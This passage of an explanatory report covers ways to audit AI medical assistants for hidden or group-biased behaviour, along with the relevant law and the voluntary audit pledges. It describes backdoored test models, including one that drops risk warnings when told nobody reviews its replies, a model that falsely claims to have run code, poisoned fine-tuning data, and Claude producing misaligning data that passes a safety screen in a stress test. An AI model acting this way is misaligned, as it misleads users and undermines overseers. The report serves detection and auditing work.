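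A ratio higher than the control's suggests that the behaviour was already there. The size of the share matters because no model learns the behaviour if the share is too small, and all of them learn it if the share is too large.

The test closest to the medical case is called *risk omission*. Kane and colleagues made a test model from Qwen3-8B that normally warned users about obvious dangers, but stopped when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. A control model always gave the warning. In one example, a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years asks which hotel to book for a marathon next month. A good reply starts with the danger of running the marathon, while a bad one only discusses hotels.

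Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the two models. The researchers then fine-tuned 5% of each model's parameters on 450 examples of missing warnings, none of which included the telltale system prompt. The test model then omitted warnings more than the control did. The method also distinguished four other test models, each with a different hidden behaviour, from their controls. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when the researchers fine-tuned 3% to 10% of the parameters.

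The method could also work without a control model. When Kane and colleagues trained the risk-omission model on examples of all five behaviours in turn, it quickly learned its own behaviour but not the others. Three of the other four models did the same. The exception was the model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that all five models were slow to learn.

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. One of them treats users differently depending on who they say they are, and is more positive towards people who say they do safety research at Anthropic. The examples for that model showed an assistant endorsing ideas despite evidence against them, and didn't need to show the favouritism itself. However, the researchers had selected AuditBench models whose hidden behaviour was already fairly clear.

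The method also detected the Qwen model's false claims to have run code, a behaviour that nobody had planted. With 5% of the trainable parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for these claims and 0.00 for the two behaviours that Transluce's search had failed to find.

Kane and colleagues caution that they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They also don't know how often it misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

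An eight-point gap would probably be harder to detect. The researchers trained the risk-omission model to leave out the warning whenever the condition applied, whereas the assistant in the running example still refers 82% of urgent callers in G, compared with 90% of other urgent callers. A fair assistant might also miss 10% of emergencies, so both assistants would already have some tendency to play down emergencies and might learn to do it openly at almost the same speed.

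Finding a good control could also be difficult. If the company compared its assistant with the base model, the assistant might learn faster simply because it had more practice with medical conversations. The auditor could check for this by also training both models on harmless medical replies with some unrelated quirk. The method tests only the model, so it would miss a gap caused by the system prompt, memory or retrieved documents.

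A positive result would give the auditor reason to look for an affected group, but it wouldn't identify the group. An auditor with access to the weights can try the method with fairly little computing power. Each run on the small test models took between 14 and 89 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require examples of the hidden behaviour. The auditor takes a public model they believe is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts triggers the hidden behaviour, the public model has no chance to learn it. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts that trigger the behaviour or come close to triggering it.

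The auditor gives both models a wide range of new prompts and scores each one:

score = Σ (1 − cos(sₗ, rₗ))

Here sₗ and rₗ are the suspect's and the imitator's activations at layer l, and cos is 1 if they point in the same direction, so the score is zero if they do so in every layer. The auditor ranks the prompts by score and looks for a theme among the highest, which doesn't require generating any answers from the suspect.

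Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts each. Two of their test models had hidden behaviours that depended on the user. One became inappropriately romantic when users revealed they were emotionally vulnerable. The other favoured redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means the groups of prompts most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The last two rows show how many standard deviations the prompts scored above ordinary ones.

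| | Emotional vulnerability | Claimed federal job |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, all groups (by chance) | 0.75 (0.28) | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Ranking score, top ten groups (by chance) | 0.62 (0.02) | 0.32 (0.02) |
| Prompts that met the condition | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Similar prompts that didn't meet it | 0.9 | 3.7 |

For the first model, the top groups were about anxiety, depression and the loss of a family member, so an auditor could have guessed which users to test. For the second, some of the top groups were about social policy and others about holding a federal position. An auditor would have seen both parts of the condition, but would still have had to work out that the behaviour required both.

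The researchers included a few groups of prompts because they were close to a condition, and an AI model judged which groups were relevant. An auditor without such prompts might do worse. The method was also much weaker at detecting political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models, which the researchers hadn't altered. For the DeepSeek model, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. An accidental gap in medical advice may be more like this censorship than like the behaviours the researchers planted.

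The main difficulty is that many user groups are common. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if ordinary prompts often trigger the behaviour, because the imitator then learns it too. They didn't test a condition such as dialect or gender, so we can only infer how the method would handle one.

If members of G wrote about 5% of the 10,000 ordinary prompts, they wrote about 500. Suppose the suspect takes everything written in G's dialect a little less seriously. The imitator could learn to do the same from those 500 examples, and the difference the auditor was looking for would disappear. The problem is worse with gender, because women might have written thousands of the prompts.

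The method is more likely to work if the suspect treats G differently only in emergencies. The behaviour would then need two conditions at once, as in the federal case. If one ordinary prompt in 200 describes an emergency, only two or three of the 10,000 would be emergencies from G, probably too few for the imitator to learn from. General chat would therefore be better training material than the company's own medical conversations. If a tenth of the medical conversations were urgent, 10,000 of them would include about 50 emergencies from G.

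Removing G's messages from the ordinary prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because the auditor would already have to know the group. The imitator would also never have learned how the suspect processes that group's way of writing, so all of G's messages might stand out, whether or not the advice was worse.

An unbiased model to start from may also be impossible to find, because many public models treat patient groups differently too. If the imitator already has the same bias as the suspect, the comparison won't reveal it. The method is therefore better suited to finding a bias that later training added than one that both models learned from similar text.

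### Screening the training data

A company can also look for the problem in its training data. The simplest check is to count how many examples come from each group. If only 20 of 5,000 fine-tuning conversations are from people in G, fine-tuning gave the assistant few examples of how to advise them.

Counting can also reveal biased decisions that look reasonable one at a time, such as those of the triage nurses described earlier. If 10,000 of the nurses' records were urgent cases and 500 of those came from G, the difference in referral rates between G and other patients would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The eight-point gap would be more than four times as large, so a simple comparison would almost certainly detect it.

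To make that comparison, the company must know which patients really needed urgent care, perhaps from what happened to them later. It also needs a record of each patient's group, which may not exist for something like dialect. A company that ranks answers by human preference can similarly test whether raters choose soothing answers over correct ones more often for some writing styles. But a company can usually check only the data it collected itself, not the data used to train a model it downloaded.

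Training data can also pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). In a stress test, they told Claude to produce such data for a small research model and let Claude practise against the screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The study was about misaligned behaviour in general, but a screen that checks for harmful content would probably also pass a polite reply that omits one warning.

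Mixing suspicious data with clean data isn't a reliable safeguard either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that, in small models, this can make a hidden behaviour stronger. A company that tested a suspicious batch alone and saw little effect could still have a problem after adding it to the rest of the data, so it also needs to test the model trained on the full mixture.

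Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a backdoor in certain simple models so well that no practical test can detect it, even one that uses the weights and training data. But such a backdoor responds only to inputs prepared with a secret key. This method can't hide worse advice given to 5% of an assistant's ordinary users, because an auditor who sends enough paired prompts, with and without the right cue, will see the difference.

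## Can it be caught after release, and who is in a position to look?

Once an assistant has users, their conversations become evidence too. They contain cues that an auditor would otherwise have to invent, such as a user's spelling and dialect, a symptom that emerges only after ten messages, or a note in the assistant's memory. But the company usually doesn't know the right answer for a real user or which group the user belongs to, whereas someone who writes a vignette knows the answer and chooses the group.

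### Replaying real messages

A company can test for discrimination without knowing users' real groups by having the model answer a message someone sent again, as if the user belonged to one group or another. The first large study of this kind was OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT's paying subscribers and had OpenAI's models answer them with different first names stored for the user. They used 350 names to signal two genders and four racial groups. The prompts covered 66 common tasks, six of them about health, including identifying symptoms and advising on medication.

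Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers, so people rarely had to read private chats. It looked for pairs of answers that fitted a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to go into nursing and John into medicine. Such pairs can arise by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that fitted the reverse stereotype. At first they gave GPT-4o the group for each answer, and it labelled nearly any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem.

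In random chats, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Requests for stories produced the most, with a rate above 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a medical assistant, the quality of the answers matters more. GPT-4o scored the answers of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on nine criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and the scores did not differ significantly by gender or race.

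That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but a gap in emergencies could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose one chat in 1,000 describes an emergency. A random sample of 100,000 chats would then include about 100 emergencies, and an eight-point gap would change about eight answers. GPT-4o's stereotype ratings were also uneven, matching people's ratings well for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34).

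Names are also a limited cue. ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name can't show whether the model reacts to how people write or what they write about. The source of the name also mattered, with stereotype rates about twice as high when it came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile that users write themselves.

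OpenAI added internal tests because of the study, but the health results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are not broken down by user group. Tonneau and colleagues have since compared names with other cues.

A medical company could replay only the messages that describe symptoms, changing the dialect and stored notes as well as the names, and compare the two replies to each message. It still wouldn't know which reply was right, but if the replies disagreed about urgency in 120 of 1,000 pairs, doctors would need to grade only those 120.

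Long conversations are harder to replay. Eloundou and colleagues used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next. A company could keep the whole transcript and regenerate only the final answer, but this would miss a difference that arose earlier. Suppose the assistant asks most callers with a headache whether their vision has changed, but asks callers in G less often. The transcript of a caller in G may then lack the warning sign, and the assistant would give the same poor advice to anyone with that transcript.

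### Following up on callers' health

A company or health service can check whether advice was right by looking at what happened to the caller next. If the assistant told a caller to stay at home and a hospital diagnosed an emergency three days later, the assistant probably missed it. A popular product would have plenty of cases. Detecting the gap in the running example this way would take just under 190 urgent callers from G, which means about 3,700 in total.

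Groups differ in how ill they are and in how easily they get care, which makes their outcomes hard to compare. Differences in illness can create a gap even when the assistant treats everyone alike. Suppose it tells 10% of callers with an emergency, and 80% of callers with nothing urgent, to stay at home, whatever their group. If 20% of callers in G have an emergency, against 10% of other callers, then 3.0% of the G callers told to stay at home will have an emergency, compared with 1.4% of the others. The company should therefore start with people who had a confirmed emergency and check how many of them the assistant had referred. Ideally it would compare people with the same illness.

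Differences in access to care can hide a gap in how often the assistant misses emergencies. Suppose 1,000 callers from G and 1,000 other callers need urgent care, and the assistant misses 180 in G and 100 outside it. Hospitals eventually diagnose everyone it referred. They also diagnose 90% of the missed callers outside G, but only half of those in G, because the rest can't afford a visit or live too far away. The records then show 90 missed emergencies in each group, out of 910 diagnosed emergencies in G (9.9%) and 990 outside it (9.1%). The gap appears to be less than one percentage point when it is actually eight. Death records and follow-up calls to a random sample of callers would recover some of the missing cases.

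Outcomes can't show why the assistant missed more people in G, either. The company could replay the missed cases without the cue. It should also replay them unchanged, because some of the mistakes would disappear on a second run anyway.

### Estimating who belongs to the group

Following up on callers shows a gap only if the company knows which of them belong to G. It can ask them, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Health researchers and financial regulators in the United States often estimate race from a person's surname and address instead, using Bayes' rule:

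P(G | name, place) = P(G | name) × P(place | G) / [P(G | name) × P(place | G) + P(not G | name) × P(place | not G)]

Suppose 30% of people with a caller's surname belong to G. If 2% of G's members live in her neighbourhood, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, the probability that she belongs to G rises from 30% to 63%. This calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

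Mistakes in these estimates usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose the method correctly assigns 80% of the callers in G and wrongly assigns 2% of the others to it. Because G is small, about a third of the people assigned to G don't belong there. The referral rate is 84.6% for the people assigned to G and 89.9% for the rest, so the measured gap is 5.3 points instead of the true 8.

A company that knew these error rates could correct for them if the errors were random, but often they aren't. Members of G who have common surnames or live in mixed neighbourhoods are the hardest to recognise. If they also write more like people outside G, and the assistant reacts to writing style, the method will mainly pick out the members who get the worst advice, and the corrected estimate of the gap would be too large. The method is useless for some groups, since a surname and an address reveal little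 about disability or sexuality.

Collecting better labels conflicts with privacy. To check whether its assistant treats a minority fairly, a company would have to record users' race or religion and connect it to their medical histories, and a leak could do them serious harm. A stored label could also become a new cue if the assistant could access it through its memory. A hospital or another trusted body could limit these risks by holding the labels and diagnoses, receiving only the assistant's verdicts, and reporting totals for each group. It would have to withhold very small totals, because they can identify individuals.

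### Testing after every change

A good result applies only to the version the auditor tested. In the OpenAI study, on tasks that included medical advice, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as high before the last stage of training as after it. If one stage of training can reduce a bias that much, later fine-tuning might bring it back. A new line in the system prompt or a change to the memory might also do so.

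A company can keep a fixed set of paired prompts and run it before each release. It should withhold some pairs from the people who train the model. Otherwise, training may correct the answers to the test prompts without closing the gap in the advice real users get.

A company that tests a fair assistant every week at the usual 5% threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should confirm any alarm on fresh cases before cancelling a release.

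The company should also compare the groups within each version, as well as comparing each version with the previous one. If each of eight updates widened the gap by one point, no single change would look alarming, but the last version would have an eight-point gap.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. Retesting every quarter would not be often enough for an assistant whose system prompt changes every week.

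### What each party can see

An individual patient can't detect the gap, because she never sees the answer that someone else would have received. She could ask again from a new account without the cue, but a single different answer proves little, since models often give different answers to the same question. A patients' organisation could pool its members' experiences. But even if the assistant had missed 9 of 50 members' emergencies, that could be chance, because an assistant that missed 10% of everyone's emergencies would miss at least that many about 6% of the time. The organisation would also hear mostly from people with complaints.

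| | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own answers | Anyone else's answers |
| Outside researchers | Answers to any prompt they send, and the weights if these are public | Real conversations, the system prompt, users' stored memories |
| Hospitals | Diagnoses, and often patients' recorded sex, race and language | Conversations with an outside app, and people who never came in |
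| Developers | Conversations, memories, the system prompt and the weights | Later diagnoses, and most users' groups |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Gaps that nobody has measured or reported |

Outside researchers can run useful tests with little access. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek using only a downloaded model and some invented customers. But outsiders may be testing something different from the product. Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions that ChatGPT used to pass on a user's profile, so that others could run similar tests, but they couldn't do the same for its memory. Memory produced the higher stereotype rates, so an outsider using the published instructions would have found lower rates than some users faced.

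Developers can run the most thorough checks, but outsiders can't confirm the results. Eloundou and colleagues note that nobody else can fully reproduce their findings, because the chats are private. A hospital that runs its own assistant may be in the best position to check, since it has both the conversations and the diagnoses. But it might need years to see 190 urgent callers from a small group unless it pooled its records with other hospitals.

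### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Covered organisations must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. Fierce Healthcare lists screening as one use of these tools, so a hospital's triage assistant would probably count.

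In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. The notice of the decision in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't list the section on decision support tools among those parts, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The rule may not apply to a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, because such a company may receive no federal money. The specific duty to look for risks is also narrower than the ban. It covers tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, such as race or sex, and a caller's dialect may not count as such an input. A hospital whose assistant reacted to dialect could still break the ban, but it might have had no specific duty to look for the problem.

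An unintended racial gap may also be harder to challenge than it was. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule by which the US health department (HHS) stopped treating disparate impact as discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin in federally funded programmes. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. It is unclear how far the change weakens the 2024 rule, but HHS now seems less likely to act on unintended racial gaps.

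On paper, the European Union's AI Act would cover an unintended gap in the quality of medical advice between groups. It classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, take measures against those biases, and keep monitoring the product after release. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which eases the conflict between checking for bias and protecting privacy. But these duties may not apply to a general chatbot if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

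The timing is another weakness. The EU rules were originally due to apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent. The ban could apply to someone who deliberately trained an assistant to give a protected group worse advice, but it wouldn't apply to a gap that came from old textbooks or careless ratings. It's less clear whether it would apply to a company that discovered such a gap and left it in place. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so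 a patient can't sue under it.

She might not need discrimination law. She could sue for negligence if she could show that the advice was careless and that following it harmed her, regardless of what the assistant tells other people. In the EU, revised product liability rules treat software as a product and let courts order a company to disclose evidence. They cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But such a lawsuit is about the advice one person received, and it could succeed without anyone learning that her group gets bad advice more often.

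### The audits promised to the White House

Six companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that calls for outside audits of their safety controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the risks those controls should cover: cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The list doesn't include bias, but the controls should also monitor models' "alignment", and an auditor could argue that an assistant that gives one group worse advice is misaligned. However, Mascellino doesn't report any requirement that auditors test for this.

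The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent, and warns that customers could mistake a favourable but narrow report for approval of the whole system. An auditor could approve OpenAI's controls on hacking and weapons without ever comparing the advice that ChatGPT Health gives to two patients with the same symptoms.
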